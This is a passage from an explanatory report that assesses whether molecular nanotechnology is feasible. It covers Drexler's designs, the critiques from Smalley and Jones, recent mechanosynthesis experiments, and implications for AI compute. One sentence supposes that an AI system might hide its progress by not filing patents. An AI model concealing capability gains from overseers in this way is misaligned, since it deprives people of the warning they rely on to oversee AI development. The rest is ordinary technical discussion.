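The difficulty lies in combining the parts that molecular machines make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the factory in *Nanosystems*, which starts from a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices pick out the right molecules and line them up. Mills with moving belts then press reactive molecules together to build blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Arms join these into larger blocks, which go to larger and slower arms, through ten stages in all. Drexler called this convergent assembly. In his example, if a car has a thousand pieces,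 each piece has a thousand smaller ones, and so on, only ten levels separate the car from its molecules.

The factory weighs about a kilogram and makes a one-kilogram product in about an hour, so it could copy itself in roughly that time if it could make all its own parts. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) analyzes power, radiation damage and the joints between blocks for a similar design, and argues that such a factory should be able to duplicate itself.

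| Capability | Drexler's figure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Placing molecules | over 10^6 operations per second per device | reactions that reliably finish in under a microsecond |
| Making products | 1 kg in under 10^4 seconds, or 2.8 hours | all ten stages working together with low friction |
| Strength of large parts | over 5 × 10^10 pascals | material almost free of flaws at full size |
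| Electric motors | over 10^15 watts per cubic metre | very small motors, or short bursts |
| Logic gates | 10^−26 cubic metres, switching in 0.1 nanoseconds | rods that slide with little friction |
| Computers | 10^16 instructions per second per watt | the same, and few erased bits |

Several of these figures describe a single component and mislead if applied to a large block of them. The Foresight Institute's *More energy* calculates that enough motors to handle all the sunlight reaching the Earth would fit in a small apartment. But the *Nanosystems* passage it quotes adds that a cubic metre of these motors presumably could not run steadily at that power, because nothing could cool it.

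In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Jacob Rintamaki (2024), a nanotechnology enthusiast who was planning his own experiments, checked the list against the book's calculations. He found that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but he expected real machines to be slower and weaker. He withheld judgement on the one-hour factory. Motors, gears and sensors might each lose a little more energy than Drexler assumed, and the losses would compound. He also complained that Drexler seldom specified a complex system in full, so critics cannot test the factory on a computer as they can a bearing whose atoms all have known positions.

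Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in the book only in a heading. What assemblers could make became the main issue in Drexler's argument with the chemist Richard Smalley.

### Smalley's fingers

Smalley, of Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a chemical reaction involves about ten neighbouring atoms as well as the one that moves, and that a machine would have to control them all. It would need about ten manipulators within a nanometre or so, and they would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers"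 problem, in which an atom would bond to the manipulator that carried it and would not come off in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published with three further letters (Baum 2003, *Nanotechnology*). He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that control individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, do precise chemistry without such fingers.

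This is a good answer to Smalley's "fat fingers" objection. Stickiness is also less of a problem than he suggested, because a tool can release its load if the target holds the load more strongly when they touch. By 2003 a Japanese team had used the tip of a microscope to lift single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but thought it counted against Drexler's assembler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that water destroys, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that either the assembler was a water-based life form with the same limits, or Drexler was relying on a vast area of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

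Smalley overstated the need for water. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov's group at MIT had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. But those enzymes were made in watery cells and kept a little water bound to them, so this work doesn't show that molecular machines could operate in a vacuum.

Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and arms to bring molecules together, and would contain no enzymes. He called this machine-phase chemistry. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and may react at any suitable site. An arm can hold two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, and it can keep them away from everything else. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose different molecules or a different target.

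Smalley thought this assumed what it needed to prove. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Atoms have to move in a coordinated way through many dimensions at once, and an arm controls only a few. He expected the reactions that work reliably to make up "a very, very short list". He ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work.

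It was no such admission, but neither Smalley nor Drexler showed whether the list is long enough. Drexler could point to the thousands of reactions chemists use in flasks, but those reactions depend on solvents and on molecules that are free to rotate, and each would need testing again on the end of an arm. A factory needs a set of reactions that can build all its parts, including the tools that carry out the reactions. Nobody had such a set in 2003, and calculation could only suggest candidates.

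### Jones and the stickiness of small things

Richard Jones, a British physicist who studies soft materials such as polymers, made a more detailed case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and in later essays. He pointed out that a cell's machinery is floppy, wet and always in motion, unlike a miniature car factory, and he thought there were good physical reasons for this.

Water molecules strike a small object from all sides and keep it moving at random, which is called Brownian motion. Cells use this motion to help proteins fold and find their partners, and many molecular motors work by letting random movements through in one direction and blocking them in the other. A rigid machine has to resist the motion. Drexler replies with the calculation of the jitter, according to which a stiff enough arm can resist it in a vacuum. Rintamaki agrees that *Nanosystems* deals rigorously with Jones's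 worry about position.

Surface forces are harder to dismiss. Even molecules that form no chemical bond attract one another weakly, and between flat surfaces these attractions add up. Two flat diamond faces 0.3 nanometres apart pull together with a pressure of roughly 6,000 atmospheres. If the contact is ten nanometres square, the force is about 6 × 10^−8 newtons, enough to bend an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by six nanometres. A part that touched the wrong surface could stick to it. Drexler included these forces in his calculations and proposed using them, for instance to hold interlocking parts together. That works for planned contacts, but a machine would also need either very reliable control to prevent unplanned ones or some way to pull parts free.

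Jones also doubted that small diamondoid parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a bare surface have unused bonds and often shift position to complete them. Diamond only a few nanometres across can form a surface layer more like graphite. The usual remedy is to cap the loose bonds with hydrogen. This works well on flat diamond, but designers would have to check that it works for each gear and bearing. The factory also has to take in raw materials without letting in contaminants that would disable its tools. Drexler designed a series of sorting wheels for this, each of which would let the wanted molecule through and reject most others.

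Friction remains the least certain quantity. Drexler calculated that drag between smooth surfaces would be small and would fall in proportion to speed, so that a machine running ten times slower would lose about a tenth as much energy per movement. Experiments in 2004 support him by demonstrating superlubricity, in which surfaces slide with a friction coefficient below 0.01. But Rintamaki reports that researchers have since found more ways for nanoscale machines to lose energy than Drexler counted. He also objects that Drexler's model of two sliding surfaces neglects how they deform each other. He expects that error to matter most for mechanical computers, where many rods slide past one another, and less for making solid blocks.

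Jones argued that Drexler's design had several unsolved problems, not that it was impossible. But a design with such problems doesn't establish a lower bound on what molecular machines can do. The factory might still work at a tenth of the speed if friction were ten times higher than Drexler estimated, but it would not work at all if its diamondoid gears changed shape.

### Diamond against flesh

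Yudkowsky has often argued that engineered machines would outclass living ones because flesh is weak. In his account, proteins hold their shape largely by something like static cling, whereas strong covalent bonds run all the way through a diamond. Evolution never produced diamond bones because it can only make small changes that each help at the time.

A blogger who writes as bhauth disputed most of this in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, arguing that an engineer can infer little about an object's strength from the strength of its bonds. Large pieces of material break where cracks spread, and crystals crack easily along smooth planes. Diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at between 230 and 410 million pascals, less than a hundredth of the strength that Drexler listed for large parts. Spider silk, a protein, can be stronger than steel for its volume. Wood gets its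 strength from cellulose fibres, and weak forces are enough to hold these together because the fibres touch over a large area.

One commenter answered that nanotechnology could bring a material close to its theoretical strength by giving it the right fine structure, as evolution did for silk, so bond strength would matter after all. This is fair, but it assumes the factory already exists. Another commenter asked why anyone needed such strength, since a machine that had consumed a forest could spread its solar collectors flat on the ground.

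The more damaging part of bhauth's argument is that enzymes would struggle to make diamond. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others. Enzymes usually join carbon atoms with help from neighbouring groups of atoms, which steady the half-finished molecule, and many of the reactions chemists use form a temporary double bond. An atom that already has three fixed carbon neighbours has no room for that. The last bond requires a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron, or something equally reactive, and a watery cell offers little protection for one. Animals make their bones from calcium phosphate instead because its ions dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. A commenter who knew some biochemistry first thought an enzyme might manage to make diamond, but then agreed that it would be "VERY hard". The surrounding diamond would also block access to the growing surface.

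bhauth went further and claimed that the reactive intermediates need extreme conditions, which only large equipment can contain. That would rule out Drexler's factory as well as diamond-making enzymes, and it is much less secure. Drexler proposed to hold each reactive molecule on a tool in a vacuum, where it has nothing to react with until the arm moves it. What bhauth's chemistry does show is that the step from protein machines to diamond machines is a big one. Drexler's 2003 plan was to start with molecular machines in solution and use them to build stiffer ones. At some point on that path, a soft machine has to do chemistry that soft machines are bad at.

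### Three claims with different evidence

"Nanotechnology" can refer to at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal. People on both sides often treat them as one.

*Some molecular machines are certainly possible, because cells are full of them.* Zyvex, a company set up to develop molecular manufacturing, calls life "empirical proof" of working molecular machines. The ribosome, for example, is a programmable machine that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify, up to about twenty a second in bacteria.

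*General self-copying factories are possible.* Bacteria partly support this claim. A bacterium can copy itself from simple chemicals in as little as twenty minutes, so physics allows a molecular factory that makes all its own parts. But bacteria mostly make proteins, fats, sugars and nucleic acids, and a ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid about once in several thousand, far more often than Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion. A general factory would also have to make computers, motors and solar cells with the same equipment it uses to copy itself. No known physical law rules out such a factory, but there are no examples of one.

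*Diamondoid factories are possible.* Living things provide little evidence for this, since they work in water with soft materials. Even Rintamaki, who hopes to build such machines, does not think biology proves that machine-phase chemistry will work. The evidence comes from calculations and a few experiments on single atoms.

The scenario's second assumption requires the general factory, but the factory doesn't have to be made of diamondoid. If diamondoid fails, engineers might build factories from modified proteins, minerals and metals. These would probably run slower than Drexler's and tolerate less heat, and they might look more like engineered organisms than machine tools. They could still be dangerous, since organisms multiply well enough to cause plagues. But the performance figures in *Nanosystems* depend on stiffness, so proponents could no longer use them to answer critics.

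In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale. Drexler had been calling for an independent review. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published the results in *A Matter of Size* (2006), as part of a wider review of federal nanotechnology research. Its committee neither ruled out molecular manufacturing nor endorsed it. The committee concluded that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency they would eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Nor could it reliably predict the best research path towards systems that greatly outperform living ones. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

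Supporters can fairly say that a committee of experts looked for a fatal flaw and did not report one, though sceptics can reply that it also declined to rely on any of the headline figures. The verdict is twenty years old, but the quantities the committee listed are still the right ones to ask about, and most of them can be determined only by experiment.

### What better matter would do for AI

Molecular manufacturing would feed back into AI mainly by making computers. Drexler left out nanometre-scale electronics and instead designed a mechanical computer in which tiny rods slide and block one another to represent ones and zeros. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, by Robert Freitas, describes the design as having a million gates in a cube 400 nanometres wide, which weighs about 10^−16 kilograms and draws 60 billionths of a watt.

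Transistors already switch in a few trillionths of a second, much faster than the rods, but the mechanical design would be smaller and use less energy. Rintamaki roughly estimates that a logic gate on a 2024 chip takes up about 1,400 times the volume of Drexler's.

The energy advantage has a theoretical limit. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's B200, a 2024 AI chip still widely used in data centres, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 2.2 × 10^−13 joules, roughly 80 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

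Ordinary computing can't close most of this gap. One eight-bit operation erases perhaps a thousand bits as it passes through the circuit, which cuts the gap to a factor of about 80,000. A circuit that uses only the minimum energy for each bit also makes constant mistakes, because heat flips the bits. To keep errors down to a few in a billion billion, each switch needs about 40 times k_B × T. The operation then uses about 1.7 × 10^−16 joules, roughly 1,300 times less than on the B200. Wires and leaking current use energy too. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional silicon could become about 200 times more efficient than the processors of the time.

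So a gain of a few hundredfold to a thousandfold is plausible, and better chips might provide much of it without any molecular machinery. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about twenty years.

Reducing energy use further would require reversible computing, in which the machine avoids erasing bits and recovers the energy it used to switch them. Drexler's gates are partly reversible. *Nanomedicine* gives their loss as 1.3 × 10^−23 joules per cycle, about 220 times below Landauer's figure, which is possible because the gates erase no bits. The registers, which do erase bits, use most of the power. Ralph Merkle, who worked with Freitas on self-copying machines, has suggested that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction by another factor of a hundred. But reversible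 machines save energy by running slowly, so they need more hardware for the same work. These estimates all depend on friction, the weakest part of Drexler's calculations.

The larger effect of a molecular factory would be cheap hardware. A factory that produced a kilogram of computers an hour, along with more factories, would end the shortage of compute that could slow an intelligence explosion. A kilogram of Drexler's computers would carry out about 6 × 10^24 instructions a second. That equals more than a billion B200 chips, though the comparison is very rough because an instruction and an eight-bit operation are different amounts of work.

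The same kilogram would draw 600 megawatts, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Drexler designed a cooling system for dense computers that pumps a slurry of ice particles through branching channels and can remove 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre. By his figures, this takes nearly a litre of slurry per second for each cubic centimetre. Electricity and heat would therefore replace chips as the limit on AI.

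None of this can help start an intelligence explosion. An AI system running on ordinary chips would have to design and build the first molecular factory before the factory could make computers that speed up the AI.

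## Laboratory progress in building with atoms and molecules

Nobody has built the machines that Drexler's calculations describe. The scenario's third assumption is that AI systems or people could get from today's tools to such machines quickly, and whether that is plausible depends partly on how far apart the two are. Researchers have worked toward them in three ways: moving atoms with the tip of a microscope, designing molecules that assemble themselves, and rewriting the genomes of living cells, which can already copy themselves.

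### Atoms moved one at a time

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so a computer can map individual atoms as the tip passes over them. An atomic force microscope measures the force on the tip instead. With either instrument, an operator can also move atoms or molecules by bringing the tip close enough to them.

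In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, physicists at IBM, spelled "IBM" by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a probe. They worked at 4 kelvin (−269°C) because xenon barely sticks to nickel and would drift away if the surface warmed up. Sliding loosely held atoms is still the most common way to build with a probe. In 2016 a group at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data by sliding chlorine atoms on copper at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used about 8,000 atoms, one for each bit.

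Machine parts need strong covalent bonds, which are much harder to handle. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka removed and replaced single silicon atoms by pressing the tip of a force microscope against the silicon at 78 kelvin. They applied no voltage, so force alone broke and made the bonds. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote patterns at room temperature by repeatedly swapping silicon atoms on a tip for tin atoms in a surface. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), which reviews two decades of work in Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, calls this pair of elements "bespoke". The swap depends on a lucky combination of chemistry and energies that other materials do not share.

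The technique closest to practical use starts with silicon covered by a layer of hydrogen. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, leaving reactive spots. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe how researchers have used such patterns to make wires and logic gates, and how others hope to build quantum computers by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon with similar precision. In 2017 two groups worked out how to put a missing hydrogen atom back, which Moriarty's group had tried and failed to do. This lets an operator correct mistakes.

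Putting atoms down from the tip is harder than sliding them because it changes the tip. Microscopists seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of a tip, and they usually repair a bad tip by pushing it into the surface until it works again. Alonso Perez and colleagues show an electron microscope picture of a tip that had done precise work for a long time, and its end looks mangled. They once set down five copper atoms one after another, but a clump of atoms usually came off after the first one. (Other groups have set down hundreds of single atoms.) They also built a compact triangle of three copper atoms by lowering each new atom from above. When they slid a third atom up to a pair, they always got a straight line. They have only tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster more than one layer high.

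### Why the diamond project stalled

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build the kind of factory Drexler had described. They planned to make diamond by mechanosynthesis, then to program the assembly of complex parts, then to run huge numbers of tools in parallel. They expected to finish these three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

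Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. One of their designs was a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and pressed the pair onto a diamond surface. They calculated that the pair would bond easily to the diamond, but when the tool pulled away, ripping the pair back off took less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

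Moriarty led the only experimental team. He had criticised Drexler's ideas in a published debate and thought even the simplest of these reactions was close to impossible in practice, but he agreed to try. The work began in 2008. After ten months, his team had a few blurred images of diamond and had not attempted a reaction.

The obstacle was tip repair, which the theorists had not considered. When a silicon tip loses its fine point, an operator can restore it by pressing it into the silicon sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip failed, the team had to carry it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of preparation, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C and cooling.

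The team switched to silicon and had more success. Pairs of atoms on a silicon surface lean to one side, and at about 5 kelvin the team used the pull of the tip to make a chosen pair lean the other way. This worked as a mechanical switch, though in hundreds of attempts on undisturbed silicon they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. The diamond project never got far enough to test whether mechanosynthesis on diamond is possible.

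### Carbon from a purpose-made molecule

Freitas and Merkle continued their work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company founded in Ottawa in 2017. Freitas, Merkle and colleagues patented some of their methods in *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, which CBN owns. When a CBN researcher announced *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), the first experimental paper on these tools, he explained that patent applications had taken the place of journal articles, so the field had looked less active than it was.

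CBN avoids the problem of not knowing the tip's structure by turning the microscope upside down. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat end, where the building takes place. Tall molecules stand below it on a second piece of silicon. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the chip and can also act as a tool. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so every tool has the same known structure. Each molecule has a body shaped like a small cage, similar to a fragment of diamond, with three legs to hold it upright. At the top, a germanium atom holds two carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps them until the operator needs them.

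Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they transfer the carbon at 4 kelvin:

1. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip and leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. A second pulse, away from the building site, knocks the iodine off the tool.
3. The operator lines the tool up with the two silicon atoms, sets the voltage to zero and brings the surfaces together, going 50 picometres deeper on each attempt. (That is about a third of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond.) After each attempt the operator takes an image.
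4. Eventually the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the tool withdraws, its germanium–carbon bond breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

They repeated this with fresh tools to draw an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of an existing one. The four atoms joined into a chain that settled across the surface, a structure nobody had reported before. The carbon stayed in place for days or weeks.

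Cowie and colleagues then counted how often each step worked as they built two such chains side by side. The four transfers succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. About one in fifteen of the 351 attempts failed, most often because the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon. At these rates, all four transfers would succeed in a row about 70 per cent of the time. A hundred transfers at the average rate would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries, whereas Drexler aimed for one error in a trillion.

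A builder who can find and undo mistakes does not need such a low error rate, and CBN has made a start on this. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon without the hydrogen layer. There the germanium tool delivered carbon in only 54 per cent of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. So they adapted the tool to remove silicon, replacing its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, though a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size, and showed that it could pick up a stray atom left on the surface by an earlier step.

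These results answer part of Smalley's objection that reactions between positioned molecules would rarely give the product an engineer wanted. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written by an advocate, reasonably describes them as the beginning of an experimental answer to the old dispute. Reliable positional chemistry in a vacuum now exists for a handful of reactions, but the list is still very short, as Smalley predicted.

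There is some reason for caution about what the images show. The microscope does not identify elements directly, so CBN's researchers compare their pictures with simulated ones. Alonso Perez and colleagues recall that they and others once saw bright lines between molecules, where they expected weak chemical bonds. Similar lines later appeared between atoms that were not bonded, because the flexible end of the tip was producing them. CBN also has evidence from the tool itself, which images differently after it has given up its carbon. But the raw data behind the silicon work are the company's intellectual property, which makes independent checking harder.

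### Handing the controls to a machine

Cowie and colleagues do not say how long a transfer takes. The best recent figure for speed comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system trained there to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper at 9.7 kelvin. One program finds the molecules in the microscope image. Another sets the voltage, current and tip speed, and learns from a score that rises as the molecule gets closer to its target. The system arranged 37 molecules so that electrons on the copper behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

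This took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Each molecule therefore needed about 24 attempts and 40 minutes. At this pace, placing the four million atoms of Drexler's assembler arm would take about 300 years, compared with about four seconds at the rate he wanted.

Narasimha and colleagues call the system semi-automated, because a person had to restore the tip when it changed. AZoNano therefore overstates the system's independence when it describes it as running for more than 25 hours without an operator. Software may soon restore the tip too. According to *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), researchers have already used machine learning to recondition tips and recognise surface features while making devices on silicon, though full automation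 is still to come.

Automation saves a skilled person's time, so one person could look after many microscopes. It does less to speed up each microscope, which still has to scan the surface before and after a move.

A probe microscope is very far from copying itself. It is a large instrument with thousands of manufactured parts, and it builds flat patterns of tens or thousands of atoms. CBN's tools are made by ordinary chemistry in flasks, and each one delivers its carbon once. The next steps are to build a rigid structure upwards from the surface and to reload a used tool. A good structure to aim for would be a cage like the one in the tool's body, since one tool would then have made part of another.

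### Molecules that assemble themselves

Self-assembly can make enormous numbers of structures, but without control over each atom. In DNA origami, a chemist mixes one strand of DNA, about 7,000 units long, with many short strands. Each short strand sticks to two or more chosen places on the long one and pulls them together, so the long strand folds into a planned shape. Shvydun and colleagues list boxes, gears and rotors among the results. One small batch yields about a trillion copies.

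A typical flat DNA structure has about 200 points where chemists can attach a molecule, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. Neighbouring points are therefore six or seven nanometres apart, more than 40 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. DNA also bends easily. Chemists know which atoms are bonded to each other in such a structure, but they cannot hold a reactive molecule still enough to choose which of several neighbouring atoms it reacts with.

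DNA devices can move. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long on a square platform and used electric fields to swing it within milliseconds. The arm could carry molecules or small particles over tens of nanometres. In 2023 a group at New York University built a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across. Driven by changes in temperature and ultraviolet light, the robot picked up separate parts, lined them up, held them while they joined, let go and returned to its starting position. It could also assemble copies of itself.

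This comes closer to Drexler's replicator than anything made with a probe, but the robot only arranges large DNA parts that people have made and added to the solution. People also supply the signals that drive each step. To make its own parts, such a system would have to produce DNA strands from simple chemicals.

Other chemists have built moving parts from much smaller molecules. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023) traces the work that earned the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Jean-Pierre Sauvage linked two ring-shaped molecules in 1983, Fraser Stoddart threaded a ring onto a molecular axle in 1991, and Bernard Feringa made a rotor that kept turning in one direction in 1999. Feringa's group later mounted four such rotors on a frame, and in 2011 used the tip of a microscope to drive this "car" about six nanometres across copper. Such motors show that synthetic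 molecules can do controlled mechanical work, but chemists make them in bulk by conventional reactions, and none of the motors builds another.

David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester came nearer to programmable assembly. In 2013 they made a molecular ring that moves along a track and picks up amino acids in the order they sit on it. About 10^18 of the machines worked in parallel, and each took around 12 hours to form one bond. A human ribosome forms about two a second, according to Contrary Research, so it is nearly 90,000 times faster. Leigh's machine also uses up its instructions, because the amino acids on the track are both the program and the raw material. Chemists still lack a synthetic machine that can read a reusable program, as a ribosome does, and make something longer than a few units.

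### Cells with rewritten genomes

Unlike systems built by the other routes, bacteria can already both copy themselves from simple ingredients and make useful products. Patients have used human insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982. Researchers do not yet know how much of the organism people can design.

In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States synthesised a bacterial genome of about a million DNA letters and put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived using the synthetic genome. Six years later the institute cut the genome down to 473 genes, the smallest of any organism that can grow on its own in the laboratory. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, divided about every three hours. Its makers had found by trial and error that the cell needed 149 genes whose functions they did not know.

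In 2025 a group at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, reported a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* whose synthetic genome uses only 57 of the usual 64 three-letter DNA words. The spare words could eventually stand for building blocks that natural proteins lack. That same year, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 worked. These viruses can copy themselves only inside a living bacterium, which supplies the machinery.

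All of these projects started with a working cell. Other groups are trying to build one from purified parts, and their mixtures of ribosomes and a few dozen kinds of protein can already make new proteins from DNA. To become a replicator, such a mixture must rebuild all its components, including the ribosomes, and keep dividing for generation after generation. Until then, engineers can make custom cells only by modifying ones that evolved.

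Of the three routes, engineered life is therefore the closest to a system that copies itself and makes other things, but its products are the least like those of Drexler's factory. Some organisms do make hard materials, such as the glassy shells of diatoms and the tiny magnets in certain bacteria. But nobody can yet program a cell to build a motor or a computer chip from an engineer's design. The next step is much more modest, which is to have a cell make a rigid, non-protein part in a shape the engineer has chosen.

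### The figures side by side

A dash in the table means that there is no comparable figure.

| Work | What it produced | Reliability | Temperature | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1990 | 35 xenon atoms in a pattern | — | 4 K | — |
| Oyabu and colleagues, 2003 | single silicon atoms removed and replaced | — | 78 K | — |
| Delft, 2016 | about 8,000 bits, one chlorine atom each | — | 77 K | — |
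| Narasimha and colleagues | 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a pattern | about 24 attempts per molecule | 9.7 K | 40 minutes per molecule |
| Cowie and colleagues | up to 18 carbon atoms in a pattern | 84 to 97% per transfer | 4 K | — |
| Blue and colleagues | about 10 silicon atoms removed in sequence | 163 of 163 attempts | 4 K and 77 K | — |
| DNA origami | a trillion copies, each with about 200 attachment points | — | near room temperature once folded | hours per batch |
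| Leigh's ring, 2013 | chains of a few amino acids | — | — | 12 hours per bond |
| JCVI-syn3.0, 2016 | a whole living cell | — | 37°C | 3 hours per copy |

No approach is best on every measure. Scanning probes offer the finest control, but they are slow and mostly need extreme cold. DNA and cells can make vast numbers of structures at ordinary temperatures, but they work in water and build with soft materials.

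Of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler, Richard Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone expected more from soft molecules such as DNA, while Moriarty preferred probes. Drexler plans to use soft machines to build hard ones. Jones doubts that this can be done, and none of the experiments in the table has attempted it. Shvydun and colleagues see scaling up as a huge barrier in any case, because a larger structure has more places where something can go wrong.

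### Forty years without an assembler

Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and nobody has built an assembler since. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that building one is much harder than he thought. In 2015 Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is difficult, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding.

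Drexler's supporters reply that hardly anyone has tried. The United States budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, but most of the money went to materials and other nearer-term goals, and Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing in US research. The Foresight Institute, the best-known organisation promoting Drexler's ideas, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

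One company, CBN, has since had about that much to spend. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), CBN's project had a budget of C$220 million (roughly US$170 million at the time), including C$40 million from the government. CBN's sister company prints banknotes and passports and wanted security features that forgers could not copy. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the plan was to develop commercial technology in five years.

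Seven years later, the largest carbon pattern that CBN has published contains 18 atoms, which counts against the idea that lack of money was the only obstacle. But CBN has also placed carbon where it intended more than nine times out of ten, something the Nanofactory Collaboration, with far less money, never managed to attempt. Funding seems to explain part of the delay, and the difficulty of the work explains much of the rest. A single company's budget is also a weak test of what more money could achieve, because building a complete factory might take the resources of a large industry.

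The experts Open Philanthropy consulted thought that a close observer of the field would very probably see dangerous abilities coming, unless someone developed them in a secret project. During CBN's long silence, anyone who read only the scientific journals would have concluded that mechanosynthesis was dead, even though CBN was filing patents on it. Patents are at least public, but a company, a government or an AI system that wanted to hide its progress would not file any.

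## How far design can replace experiment

Forty years after Drexler's first book, the largest published carbon pattern made with purpose-made molecular tools contains 18 atoms. The scenario's third assumption is that AI systems could quickly get from there to molecular nanotechnology. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, this takes about a week.

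Development time depends on how many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one and how long each takes. Faster thinking does not speed up a chemical reaction or the delivery of a new instrument, but a better thinker may need fewer experiments.

### Thinking instead of testing

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast-thinking AI systems would sometimes have to wait for experimental results (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*). But they expect less waiting than people might assume, because thought can replace some of the tests.

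An AI system could reanalyze old data, which may already contain the answer. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones, or run several tests on one sample and separate the results afterwards. It could order one bacterium that makes ten drugs rather than order all ten from a laboratory. It could build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is true.

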